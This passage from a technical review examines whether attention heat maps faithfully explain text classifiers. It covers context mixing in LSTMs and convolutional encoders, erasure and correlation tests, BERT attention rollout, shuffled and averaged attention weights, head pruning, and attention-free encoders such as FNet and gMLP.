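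c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ = (1 − m) Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ + m x̄

The last term does not depend on the weights. If α′ is a shuffled version of α, then

c′ − c = (1 − m) Σᵢ (α′ᵢ − αᵢ)xᵢ

Shuffling therefore moves the context vector only (1 − m) times as far as it would without mixing.

In the earlier example, the review "the film was dull" had word vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 4), which average (0.25, 1). The learned weights were 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and one shuffle of them was 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The score is the positive evidence minus the negative.

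| Mixing | Score, learned weights | Score, shuffled weights | Difference | Probability of "positive", learned | Probability of "positive", shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | −2.200 | 0.200 | 2.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| m = 0.5 | −1.475 | −0.275 | 1.20 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| m = 0.9 | −0.895 | −0.655 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

With no mixing, the shuffle flips the label. At m = 0.5 the label survives, and at m = 0.9 the probability hardly moves.

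Grouping the same sum by word instead of by position gives the weight that each word really has in the context vector:

c = Σⱼ [(1 − m)αⱼ + m/T] xⱼ

A heat map would show 0.6 for "dull" and 0.1 for "the", a ratio of six to one. At m = 0.9 the true weights are 0.285 and 0.235. The order is still correct, but the heat map greatly exaggerates the contrast.

The output layer could only magnify the small differences that remain along with the shared part. Multiplying the scores at m = 0.9 by ten brings the difference back to 2.4, but the scores are then −8.95 and −6.55, and both put the probability of a positive review below 0.2%.

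A convolutional encoder mixes each word only with its neighbours. With a five-word window, positions more than four words apart share no input words, so moving a large attention weight from one to the other greatly changes the context vector. The attention heat map may still highlight a position one or two words away from the word that matters.

Real recurrent encoders are less regular than the model. They usually mix in nearby words more than distant ones, and they learn which information to carry forward. In Snell and colleagues' toy task, the LSTM moved the evidence from a keyword to the last position. In such a network, even the ranking of words by attention weight can be wrong.

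### How similar the vectors are in trained LSTMs

Mohankumar and colleagues measured the similarity of position vectors directly. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each position's vector and the mean of the vectors in the text, so a value of 1 means they all point the same way. In trained LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 on the hardest bAbI task to 0.77 on the baseball and hockey messages. For vectors pointing in random directions, it was between 0.02 and 0.30.

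They then added a penalty on conicity to the training loss, which reduced conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points on 11 of the 14 datasets. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably more than in the ordinary LSTM. This is better evidence than a comparison of different encoders, because the task, the data and the type of network stayed the same.

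The penalty also shifted attention toward the words that mattered. For each classifier, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second network to select a small share of the words from which the classifier could still predict almost as accurately. On IMDB, the ordinary LSTM put 47% of its attention on the selected words, which made up 22% of the text. The LSTM trained with the penalty put 76% on a selection that made up 17%.

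Conicity differs from context mixing, because adding the same vector to every position would raise conicity without moving information between words. Shuffling the attention weights would still change the output as much as before. Conicity is also a poor predictor of how much shuffling affects the output on a given dataset. The diabetes records have a conicity of 0.61, higher than the anemia records at 0.46, yet the positive diabetes predictions are the best-known case in which shuffling matters.

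An LSTM can learn to store information in different positions to match a different set of attention weights. Meister and colleagues trained attention weights to differ as much as possible from a classifier's original ones. When they reused the original network's parameters, accuracy on IMDb fell from 90% to 76%. When they trained a new network with the same objective, accuracy stayed at 90%, although the attention weights were just as far from the originals. They infer that the new encoder had put the information in different positions.

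### Erasing weights with three encoders

Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers, one for each combination of four datasets, two layouts and three encoders. The datasets were Yahoo Answers questions on ten topics, IMDB reviews with ten possible ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews with five. The flat layout has a single attention layer over all the words. The hierarchical layout also has attention over sentences, and there they tested only the sentence weights. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

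| Dataset | Average words | Flat, recurrent | Flat, convolutional | Flat, no encoder | Hierarchical, recurrent | Hierarchical, convolutional | Hierarchical, no encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 104 | 75.5% | 73.1% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| IMDB | 395 | 49.1% | 48.2% | 45.4% | 50.3% | 48.9% | 46.1% |
| Amazon | 73 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 50.2% | 56.9% | 55.3% | 51.2% |
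| Yelp | 125 | 62.3% | 60.7% | 58.2% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 58.6% |

Replacing the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 points, and removing the encoder lowered it by 1.5 to 6.4. Removing the encoder lowered accuracy least on Yahoo Answers, where single words like "basketball" can reveal the topic. Fine distinctions between ratings seem to need more context.

Serrano and Smith first compared erasing the largest weight with erasing a random one. In the hierarchical recurrent networks, neither erasure changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts. This is surprising because the average text has only 4 to 16 sentences. They suggest that several sentences often each contain enough evidence for the decision.

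Erasing the largest attention weight almost always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random one, and in the exceptions the two weights were usually close in size. But even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two erasures often had nearly equal effects.

They then ranked the positions in four ways and, for each ranking, kept erasing in that order until the decision changed. One ranking was random, and the others used the attention weight, the gradient, and the product of the two. The gradient measures how sharply the probability of the predicted label responds to a change in each attention weight.

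In the flat recurrent networks, the decision often changed only after a large share of the positions had been erased, including some with weights so small that a heat map shows them as blank. The decision changed much sooner in the convolutional networks, and soonest in those with no encoder. We would expect this if a recurrent encoder copies the evidence to many positions, because the copies remain after the original is erased.

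A decision that changes after only a few erasures does not by itself prove that the attention weights are better, because some networks change their decisions more easily than others. Without an encoder, erasing positions at random also changed the decision quickly. On Amazon reviews, at most 12.4% of texts needed more than half of their positions erased before the decision changed, under any of the four rankings. Serrano and Smith attribute this to brittle decisions in networks that have to store everything they learn in the word vectors.

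Comparing the rankings within each network avoids this problem. In all 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking reached a change of decision first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In the networks with no encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient, which is based directly on the output, or better. Ranking by the product of the attention weight and the gradient often still did better than either alone in these networks.

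Attention compares well with the gradient when only the top-ranked position is considered. In 14 of the 24 networks, erasing the position with the most attention changed the decision more often than erasing the one with the largest gradient. The gradient's advantage in the networks with encoders must then come mostly from texts where changing the decision required erasing several positions. An attention heat map may therefore identify one important position correctly but misrepresent the importance of the others.

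The choice of encoder mattered less in the hierarchical networks. A Yelp review has seven sentences on average, so a convolutional encoder with a five-sentence window covers most of it and combines information from almost as much of the review as a recurrent encoder does. By contrast, a five-word window covers about 1% of a 395-word review.

These results leave out texts whose label never changed. After erasing every position, Serrano and Smith gave the output layer a vector of zeros. If the network gave that vector the same label as the text, there was no change to measure. The test therefore depends partly on which label a network gives to a vector of zeros.

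### Agreement with gradients, by task and encoder

Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out for every task, using Kendall's tau. Where they list figures separately for each predicted label, the table gives the average. "ADR tweets" are Twitter posts that may mention an adverse drug reaction.

| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, context-free | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
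|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| ADR tweets | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| AG News | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Diabetes | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Anemia | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| SNLI | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, one statement | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI, two statements | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
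| bAbI, three statements | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

The encoder affects agreement between attention and gradients more than the task does. With a BiLSTM, agreement averages 0.36 on the seven classification datasets, 0.39 on SNLI and 0.23 on the four question-answering datasets. With an encoder that doesn't mix context, it averages 0.71 for classification and 0.69 for question answering. Vashishth and colleagues argued that attention is more faithful on tasks that relate two texts, but with a BiLSTM, agreement is only slightly higher on SNLI than on classification, and it is lower on question answering.

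For question answering, though, the context-free networks are too inaccurate to replace recurrent ones. Jain and Wallace describe their accuracy as "markedly worse" without giving figures, but Mohankumar and colleagues report figures for similar networks. On the simplest bAbI task, accuracy fell from 99.1% with an LSTM to 42.0% without context. On CNN it fell from 63.1% to 37.4%, but on SNLI it fell only from 78.2% to 75.4%.

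The bAbI result arises because a context-free network gives "garden" the same vector whoever went there, so it can only guess among the places in the story. Its heat map may show exactly which words produced the guess. An LSTM mixes context into each word's vector, which makes its heat map harder to interpret but lets it answer the question.

### Why context-free encoders agree so well

Jain and Wallace suspected that context mixing in the recurrent encoder caused the low correlations, and the algebra supports them. With the attention weights held fixed, as in their gradients, the response of a two-label classifier's raw score to word i is

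Σⱼ αⱼ (θ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

In a recurrent network, word i affects the hidden state at every position, so all the attention weights enter the sum for its gradient. In a context-free network, word i affects only its own hidden state, so every term but one is zero and the gradient is αᵢ(θ · ∂hᵢ/∂xᵢ). This is the attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends only on the word. If that factor were equal for all words, ranking them by gradient would give the same order as ranking them by attention weight.

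The same applies to leave-one-out. In a context-free classifier, deleting a word changes no other vector or score, so it has exactly the same effect as erasing the word's weight and rescaling the others:

c′ − c = αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ) × (c − hᵢ)

A word with more weight changes the context vector c more, unless the word's own vector is already close to c. Jain and Wallace found that agreement between attention weights and leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher on average for the context-free encoder than for the BiLSTM.

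High agreement in a context-free network thus results largely from the network's design. It still helps anyone reading the heat map, but it does not show that the attention layer learned to find the important words.

Meister and colleagues located the problem more precisely by comparing attention with the importance of the encoder's vectors as well as the importance of the words. For BiLSTM classifiers, tau between attention and gradients was 0.77 for vectors and 0.36 for words on IMDb, 0.78 and 0.24 on the baseball and hockey messages, and 0.80 and 0.25 on SST. The vector figures are again high partly because a linear output layer treats the vector at every position alike. But in the same networks and on the same texts, most of the agreement is lost when importance is measured for words instead of vectors.

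Sparsemax, a replacement for softmax, can set weights to exactly zero. People often recommend it for interpretability because it leaves only a few words highlighted. In the same experiments, it raised the weights' agreement with the importance of vectors to about 0.98 on all three datasets. Agreement with the importance of words fell from 0.36 to 0.31 on IMDb, barely changed on the newsgroup messages and rose to 0.45 on SST. A sparse heat map is easier to read, but each highlighted vector may still contain information from dozens of words.

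### What rank correlation misses

Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, and in a long text most pairs consist of two unimportant words. Suppose two rankings of a 179-word review agree perfectly on the five most important words and are unrelated for the rest. Of the 15,931 pairs, 15,051 contain two unimportant words, and the rankings' agreements and disagreements on these pairs cancel out on average. Tau is about 0.06, although the two heat maps would look almost the same. The same agreement in a 19-word sentence gives a tau of 0.47.

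Tau can also overstate agreement. If attention ranks the review's words in order of importance, except that it puts the least important word first, tau is still 0.98, even though a heat map of the attention weights would show that word in the darkest colour.

Jain and Wallace gave two reasons to doubt that noise from unimportant words explains the low correlations they found. First, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention (except on SNLI). Second, attention in context-free networks agreed with both measures. Noise should have lowered these correlations too. The second reason is weaker because gradients in a context-free network are proportional to the attention weights even for the least important words, so the order of those words is not random, while in a recurrent network it may well be. The first reason avoids this problem, since both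 measures come from the same recurrent network.

Pearson correlation compares the values themselves, so tiny differences among unimportant words have little effect. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends it over Kendall's tau for this reason. Mohankumar and colleagues used it with their own LSTMs and found correlations between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDB, 0.72 on the baseball and hockey newsgroup messages and 0.58 on CNN, compared with Jain and Wallace's tau of 0.37, 0.11 and 0.20. The networks were not identical, but a gap as large as the one on the newsgroup messages suggests that unimportant words lowered tau considerably. However, one large peak in the same place can make Pearson correlation high even when the other values differ.

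The difference between tasks also appears when the measure is Pearson correlation. Mohankumar and colleagues report an average of 0.64 over eight classification datasets and 0.42 over four question-answering datasets, with 0.16 on the bAbI task that needs two statements. Their penalty on similar vectors raised these averages to 0.82 and 0.76. Most of the gap between the tasks closed when the vectors became more distinct, as it did when Jain and Wallace removed the recurrent encoder. On SNLI, however, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

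*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely et al., 2022) raises a more basic objection to any form of what it calls "agreement as evaluation". It points out that similar explanations do not always produce correlated rankings, and that nobody has justified assuming there is one ideal explanation that every method should match. The contrast between encoders is more informative than any single correlation, but tests that alter the network or its input are better still for this question.

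### Deleting words from the input

In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) deleted the words themselves, whereas Serrano and Smith erased vectors after the encoder had run. Deleting words tests more directly what a heat map appears to show. They used five classification datasets (SST, IMDB, AG News, ADR tweets and anemia records) and five encoders. One encoder was BERT with an extra attention layer on top, and they tested only that layer's weights.

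The paper mainly aims to improve attention, but it also reports results for ordinary attention, averaged over the datasets and over additive and dot-product scoring. The table shows how often deleting the highest-ranked word changed the model's decision, and what share of the words had to be deleted before it changed.

| Encoder | Decision changed by deleting the word with the most attention | Share of words deleted, ranked by attention | Share of words deleted, ranked by attention × gradient |
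|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8% | 59% | 52% |
| LSTM | 6.2% | 56% | 44% |
| GRU | 6.2% | 57% | 43% |
| Convolutional | 9.3% | 45% | 27% |
| Context-free | 8.0% | 41% | 17% |

As expected, the convolutional and context-free encoders, which mix in little or no context, score best on every measure, followed by the recurrent encoders and then BERT. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that attention becomes more important to a model when the encoder mixes in less context. The convolutional encoder scores slightly better than the context-free one on single words and slightly worse on the share of words, so a small amount of mixing seems to do little harm.

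Using a simpler encoder lowered F1 very little on these datasets. Excluding BERT, F1 scores on each dataset other than the tweets differed by at most 3 points across all encoders and both types of attention. BERT did much better on SST, scoring about 0.90 against 0.74 to 0.77 for the others. A user who wants an interpretable heat map for film reviews could replace the LSTM with a simpler encoder and lose almost no F1, but replacing BERT would lower F1 substantially on short sentences.

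Even without context mixing, ranking words by attention alone meant deleting 41% of them on average to change the prediction, compared with 17% when the weights were multiplied by their gradients. Serrano and Smith, however, had found attention about as good as gradients in networks without an encoder. The number of labels may explain the difference. With two labels, deleting a heavily weighted positive word from a negative review only strengthens the negative prediction, and the weight doesn't show whether the word is positive or negative. With five ratings, deleting a strongly positive or negative word can change a four-star prediction to three or five.

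The differences between datasets were larger than those between encoders. Averaged over all encoders, the share of words that had to be deleted, in order of attention, to change the decision was 28% for the anemia records, 38% for IMDB and 88% for the tweets. This needn't contradict the conclusion from Jain and Wallace's table that the encoder matters more, because about 88% of the tweets mention no drug reaction. As with the negative diabetes records, a decision based on the absence of evidence will survive almost any alteration, whether or not the weights are faithful. Comparing encoders on the same datasets mostly avoids this problem.

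### Keeping each vector close to its word

If context mixing causes the trouble, an alternative to giving up the recurrent encoder is to make it preserve more of each word. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that training on classification alone gives an LSTM no reason to do so, because it needs only the information relevant to the label. They tried attaching the original word vector to the encoder's vector, adding the two together, penalising the squared distance between them, and training the network to predict hidden words alongside its main task. The penalty is

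(δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

where eₜ is the word's original vector and δ sets the strength. In the toy model, all four methods would lower m.

They conclude that such training makes attention a more credible explanation of recurrent models. However, they call weights faithful when they fall mainly on the words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility. If a classifier relied on a misleading cue in its data, its attention weights would fail this standard even if they showed the cue accurately.

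Chrysostomou and Aletras instead multiplied each weighted vector by a learned score for its word, which is the same in every text. When they used their simplest version and ranked words by attention multiplied by its gradient, the share of words they had to delete fell from 43% to 16% for the GRU and from 52% to 29% for BERT, but only from 17% to 15% for the context-free encoder. When they ranked words by attention alone, the GRU's share fell only from 57% to 45%, perhaps because the weight is now just one of two numbers that multiply each vector.

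None of these methods guarantees a faithful heat map. Attaching the original word vector keeps the word at its own position, but the output layer can still take its information from the part the LSTM computed. Mohankumar and colleagues' penalty makes the vectors differ from each other, but a vector can differ because it contains information about a neighbouring word instead of its own. Shuffling the weights would then change the output a great deal, but the heat map would still highlight the wrong word.

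## Transformer encoders, where attention does the context mixing itself

In the networks described so far, an encoder mixes information between words and a single attention layer then adds up the results, so researchers can alter the attention weights without changing the position vectors. A transformer encoder such as BERT has no separate component for mixing, and uses self-attention both to build the position vectors, layer by layer, and to collect them for the prediction. Altering the weights therefore disrupts much more of the network, and a heat map of any one layer shows only a small part of how the words influenced the output.

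### From 20 weights to 57,600

The standard-sized BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads. For a 20-token sentence, each head produces a 20-by-20 grid of weights, so the model produces 57,600 weights, compared with 20 for an LSTM classifier with one attention layer.

Leaving out normalisation, the attention part of each layer computes a new vector for position i as

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ Wʰxⱼ

Here αʰᵢⱼ is the weight that head h gives to position j when position i is the query, and Wʰ is the learned transformation that the head applies to the vectors it sums. The first term, xᵢ, is the residual connection. It is an alternative path because it carries the old vector forward unchanged, whatever the attention weights are. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately.

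BERT also puts a classification token at the start of every text, and the output layer normally uses only that token's final vector. The closest equivalent to an LSTM classifier's attention weights is therefore the last layer's weights with the classification token as the query. But those weights apply to vectors that eleven earlier layers have already mixed together.

Suppose an encoder with two layers and one head processes the text "not good". In the first layer, "good" puts 0.8 of its weight on "not" and 0.2 on itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token puts 0.9 on "good" and 0.1 on itself. A heat map of the classification token's second-layer weights shows 0.9 for "good" and 0 for "not", although the vector at "good" already contains information from "not".

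Attention rollout is a common way to combine the layers. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it, rollout averages each layer's weight matrix A with the identity matrix I, to allow for the residual connection, and then multiplies the results together:

R = ½(A_L + I) × … × ½(A₁ + I)

In the example, rollout gives the classification token a weight of 0.27 on "good", 0.18 on "not" and 0.55 on itself, so "not" is now visible. But rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, and it ignores the vectors that the weights multiply. A heavily weighted full stop would still count in full even if its value vector were near zero, as in the translation models.

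Another approach is to multiply each attention weight by its gradient, because the weight alone does not show whether it affects the output. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) applies this to BERT's last layer.

### Shuffling the weights in BERT

Vashishth and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on single-sequence and pair-sequence tasks, then shuffled the trained model's attention weights in one layer, then two, and so on through the network. They did the same to a translation transformer. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, though they plot the scores without listing them. In recurrent classifiers, by contrast, shuffling the weights had lowered accuracy by only about 4 points on average.

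The drop on single-sequence tasks counts against the claim that attention is dispensable when there is only one input text. Their explanation is that a self-attention weight depends on two tokens, so the argument that attention is merely a gate no longer applies. Since a film review is still a single text when BERT processes it, this explanation implies that the importance of attention depends on whether the query changes with the input, rather than on the number of texts. The original claim holds at most for an attention layer with a fixed query, on top of an encoder that has already mixed context across the words.

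The drop also has a simpler explanation. Shuffling the attention weights in an LSTM classifier leaves the LSTM itself working normally, while shuffling them in BERT scrambles the encoder. A fairer comparison would be to scramble the connections inside the LSTM, which would presumably ruin that classifier too. The BERT result shows that the trained model depends on its attention, but it doesn't show that sentiment classification requires attention, or that BERT's heat maps are faithful.

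The layer-by-layer design also makes it hard to tell which layers matter. Shuffling the first layer's attention weights changes the vectors from which the second layer computes its queries and keys, so the second layer's attention weights change even before they are shuffled.

### Replacing the weights with averages

A gentler alteration had a much smaller effect. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced each head's weights with their average over many texts:

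C = (1/N) Σₙ Aₙ

Aₙ is the head's weight matrix for text n. With C in place, position 7's weight on position 6 is the same whatever the words are, so information still moves between words, but always in the same pattern. The researchers then froze the model and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the vectors from all its layers. For comparison, they trained another probe on the unaltered model.

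They did this with BERT and two later encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes. Across six tasks, replacing every head lowered scores by an average of 8% relative to the unaltered model. The table gives results for the smaller RoBERTa. It also includes two fixed patterns that use no data: weights that decrease with distance, and the identity matrix, which makes each token attend only to itself, so no information moves between words.

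| Task | Learned weights | Average weights | Weights decreasing with distance | Identity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Inference (MultiNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

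The scores are accuracy for sentiment and inference, F1 for paraphrase, named entities and parts of speech, and a correlation for grammaticality, where 0 is chance. (The paper says that no drop was greater than 20%, but the fall from 0.47 to 0.31 on CoLA is about a third, so the limit probably refers to points and not to relative losses.)

Part-of-speech tagging loses nothing with average weights, but it also loses only 0.06 in the identity condition, which has no mixing, because most words have a usual part of speech. A small drop with average weights can therefore mean either that fixed mixing is good enough or that the task hardly needs mixing.

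Subtracting the identity score isolates the gain from mixing. For sentiment, learned attention adds 0.11 to the identity score and average weights add 0.07, so the averages keep about 64% of the gain. The figure is 63% for grammaticality, 92% for named entities and 40% for inference. The high figure for named entities makes sense if recognising a name depends mostly on its neighbours, which a fixed pattern can supply. For inference, the model has to connect related words in the premise and hypothesis, and their positions vary from one pair to the next.

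These percentages are rough because the scores have only two decimal places, and they mean very little for paraphrase, where all four scores are within 0.05 of each other. Averaging may also not give the best fixed pattern. When Hassid and colleagues trained the fixed weights together with the probe, inference rose to 0.72, which is 60% of the gain from mixing, while sentiment stayed at 0.87. These results weakly suggest that inference needs input-dependent attention more than sentiment does, but the difference is much smaller than the one between recurrent networks.

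Replacing half of the heads usually made little difference to the score and sometimes improved it. To choose which half, Hassid and colleagues let training set the balance between learned and average weights in each head, then replaced the heads that relied least on their learned weights.

Models with better original scores lost more when all their heads were replaced. On inference, the larger RoBERTa fell from 0.81 to 0.68, so it went from 3 points ahead of the smaller one to 1 point behind. Hassid and colleagues suggest that better models rely more on input-dependent attention, and that this may be part of why they are better. However, the two sizes score nearly the same without any mixing (0.65 and 0.63), so the better model's score also has more room to drop. These explanations are hard to separate with only six models.

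Predicting hidden words, the task on which these encoders were pre-trained, is an exception to the modest losses. The log perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts words, rose by 1 to 1.5 for the smaller versions of the three models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity became roughly three to four and a half times as high. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models being specialised for the task. As evidence, they point to ELECTRA, which was pre-trained on a different task and whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting hidden words, so its performance had less room to fall. Alternatively, guessing a particular missing word may simply require information from particular other words.

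With average attention weights, RoBERTa has the same heat maps for every sentence of a given length, so the maps cannot show which words decided a particular case. Yet a probe on the model's vectors still classifies 87% of the SST-2 sentences correctly. This does not make the original RoBERTa's heat maps unfaithful, because the unaltered model may well use its learned weights even where it could have managed without them.

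### Why shuffling does more damage than averaging

In many heads, attention depends more on position than on the words. In about 90% of the average matrices, tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours. About 40% of the heads put most of their weight on the classification token or on the separators that mark where a text ends. Hassid and colleagues also kept the separators in fixed positions by moving the padding that fills up short inputs. Averaging therefore preserves attention to the separators.

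If a head always attends to the previous token, averaging its weights over many texts doesn't change them. Shuffling the weights in a 20-token sentence leaves the largest one on the previous token only one time in 20. Averaging therefore removes only what depends on the particular text, while shuffling also destroys positional patterns.

When the probe is trained also matters. Hassid and colleagues trained theirs after altering the attention weights, so it could adapt to the altered vectors, while Vashishth and colleagues used a classifier trained on the original vectors. Retraining had already made a large difference for the recurrent film-review classifier.

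The probe also receives the vectors at every position, so it can use information from the words without relying on attention. In the fine-tuned BERT, the output layer receives only the classification token, and information from the words can reach that token only through attention. The probe's access to every position helps explain how it could score 0.80 on sentiment even with the identity matrix, which destroys nearly every pattern that shuffling does. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, they cannot show how much each difference contributes.

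Hassid and colleagues' results are for pre-trained encoders, and they acknowledge that attention may behave differently after fine-tuning. Most people who look at heat maps want to explain a fine-tuned encoder.

### How many heads BERT needs

Michel and colleagues tested fine-tuned models by setting the output of individual heads to zero. In a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, most of the 144 heads could be removed individually with little effect on accuracy. They then reduced one layer at a time to its best head. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.96 points to a gain of 0.10, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

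To prune heads across the whole network, they ranked them by an estimate of how much the model's error depends on each one:

Iₕ = average of |Attₕ(x) · ∂L/∂Attₕ(x)|

Attₕ(x) is the head's output for text x, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. They removed the lowest-ranked heads first, without retraining. On MultiNLI, they could remove about 40% of the heads before accuracy fell noticeably, and it dropped sharply after that. They could remove up to 60% on SST-2 and up to 50% on CoLA and MRPC. Inference again seems to depend more on attention than sentiment does, though this result concerns how many heads are necessary, not how their weights vary with the text.

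This is a problem for heat maps that average all the heads in a model. If 40% of the heads can be removed without a noticeable loss of accuracy, those heads still supply 40% of the average map. The size of the weights does not identify them, because every head's weights sum to 1 for each query, whether or not the head is important. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the ones that mattered most. Removing one head at a time can underestimate its role, because another head may do the same job.

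### Encoders trained without learned attention

A network trained from the start without learned attention can adapt fully to its absence, so it gives a better idea of what a task requires. In *FNet*, Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) replaced all of BERT's self-attention with a Fourier transform, a fixed formula that makes each new vector a combination of the vectors at every position. The formula has no learned parameters and doesn't depend on which words are related, so only the rest of the network, mainly the feed-forward layers, can adapt to the task.

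The table compares the accuracy of several encoders of the same depth and width. QNLI is a sentence-pair task adapted from a question-answering dataset. The model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Encoder | SST-2 | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| FNet with attention in its last two layers | 94% | 78% | 88% |
| FNet | 95% | 72% | 80% |
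| Fixed random mixing | 76% | 51% | 61% |
| No mixing | 48% | 34% | 52% |

FNet does as well as BERT on sentiment, but it is 12 points behind on inference and 11 behind on QNLI. Putting attention back in the last two layers recovers half of the loss on inference and 8 of the 11 points on QNLI. (Its lead on SST-2 may mean little, as Lee-Thorp and colleagues report the best of several runs.)

Sentiment classification can work without words exchanging information. Context-free classifiers had already done well on SST, and Hassid and colleagues' probe reached 0.80 without mixing. FNet probably scored 48% in the last row because it follows BERT in predicting from the classification token, whose vector is the same for every review when there is no mixing. The inference networks with equal weights had the same problem, because the hypothesis had no other route to the classifier.

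Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, built an encoder called gMLP that learns how to mix positions but then uses the same mixing weights for every text. It splits each position's vector into two halves, Z₁ and Z₂, and computes

s(Z) = Z₁ ⊙ (WZ₂ + b)

W contains one learned weight for each pair of positions, b is a learned constant for each position, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The multiplication lets the content of one position interact with the content of another, even though W is fixed after training. They also tested a version with one small attention head added to each layer. In SQuAD, the model must find the answer to a question in a passage, and the second version includes questions that the passage does not answer. The table gives accuracy for SST-2 and MultiNLI and F1 for SQuAD.

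| Encoder | SST-2 | MultiNLI | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 78.6 |
| gMLP | 94.2 | 83.7 | 86.7 | 70.1 |
| gMLP with small attention heads | 93.4 | 85.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 |

Without attention, gMLP is slightly better than BERT on sentiment, 1.9 points worse on inference, and 3.5 and 8.5 points worse on the two versions of SQuAD. Adding one small attention head per layer closes these gaps, while BERT has 12 heads of that size in each layer. The same difference between tasks appeared at all four model sizes in another experiment, where gMLP was better than a transformer on SST-2 but 1.7 to 3.8 points worse on MultiNLI.

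Liu and colleagues suspected that attention helps align the two sentences. They supported this with heat maps of the small heads, where the large weights mostly connect premise words to hypothesis words. The maps are plausible, and the higher scores show that the heads are useful. But Liu and colleagues did not alter the large weights, so they did not test whether the predictions depend on them.

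A larger model can also make up for the lack of attention. A gMLP with 941 million parameters scored 82.1 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 81.0 for a large BERT with 336 million. Attention therefore takes fewer parameters to relate a question to a passage, but it is not the only way to do so.

The gap on inference is much smaller for gMLP than for FNet, probably because gMLP learns its mixing weights and can multiply the contents of two positions. Both gaps are much smaller than the 27 points that a recurrent network lost on MultiNLI when Vashishth and colleagues retrained it with equal attention weights. Fixed mixing still combines the two sentences, whereas equal weights in that network removed the hypothesis from the calculation.

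Salama, Youssef and Diab (2026), in *WNet*, went further and tested a mixer that joins tokens only in fixed pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. No token receives information from outside its pair, however many layers the network has. The classifier then averages the vectors at all positions, so every token can still affect the prediction.

In a preliminary run with small four-layer models, this encoder matched BERT on SST-2 (80.2% vs. 79.7%) and almost matched it on QNLI (61.0% vs. 61.4%). On MultiNLI it reached 49.6%, compared with 54.4% for BERT and 46.8% for FNet. Salama and colleagues argue that models of this size can largely solve sentiment and question matching just from which words appear. The SST-2 result supports this, but on QNLI even BERT was only 11 points above chance after this short training, so the near tie is weak evidence that the task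 doesn't need attention.

### Are the weights faithful in a working encoder?

All these experiments concern what a task or a model needs. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) instead tests faithfulness by ranking the tokens of each input in various ways and masking them by rank, using BERT models fine-tuned on SST-2, IMDB and AG News.

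They used two complementary measures, each averaged over several shares of top-ranked tokens. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's output for a label falls when the top-ranked tokens are masked. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those tokens remain. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Rankings based on attention weights alone did notably worse than those that also used gradients. The gradient-based rankings started from

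M = average over layers and heads of A × max(0, G)

where G is the gradient of the label's score with respect to each attention weight. The maximum removes weights that count against the label. When Eggen and colleagues ranked tokens by the classification token's row of M, the results were similar to those of SHAP, a method that runs the model many times with different words masked.

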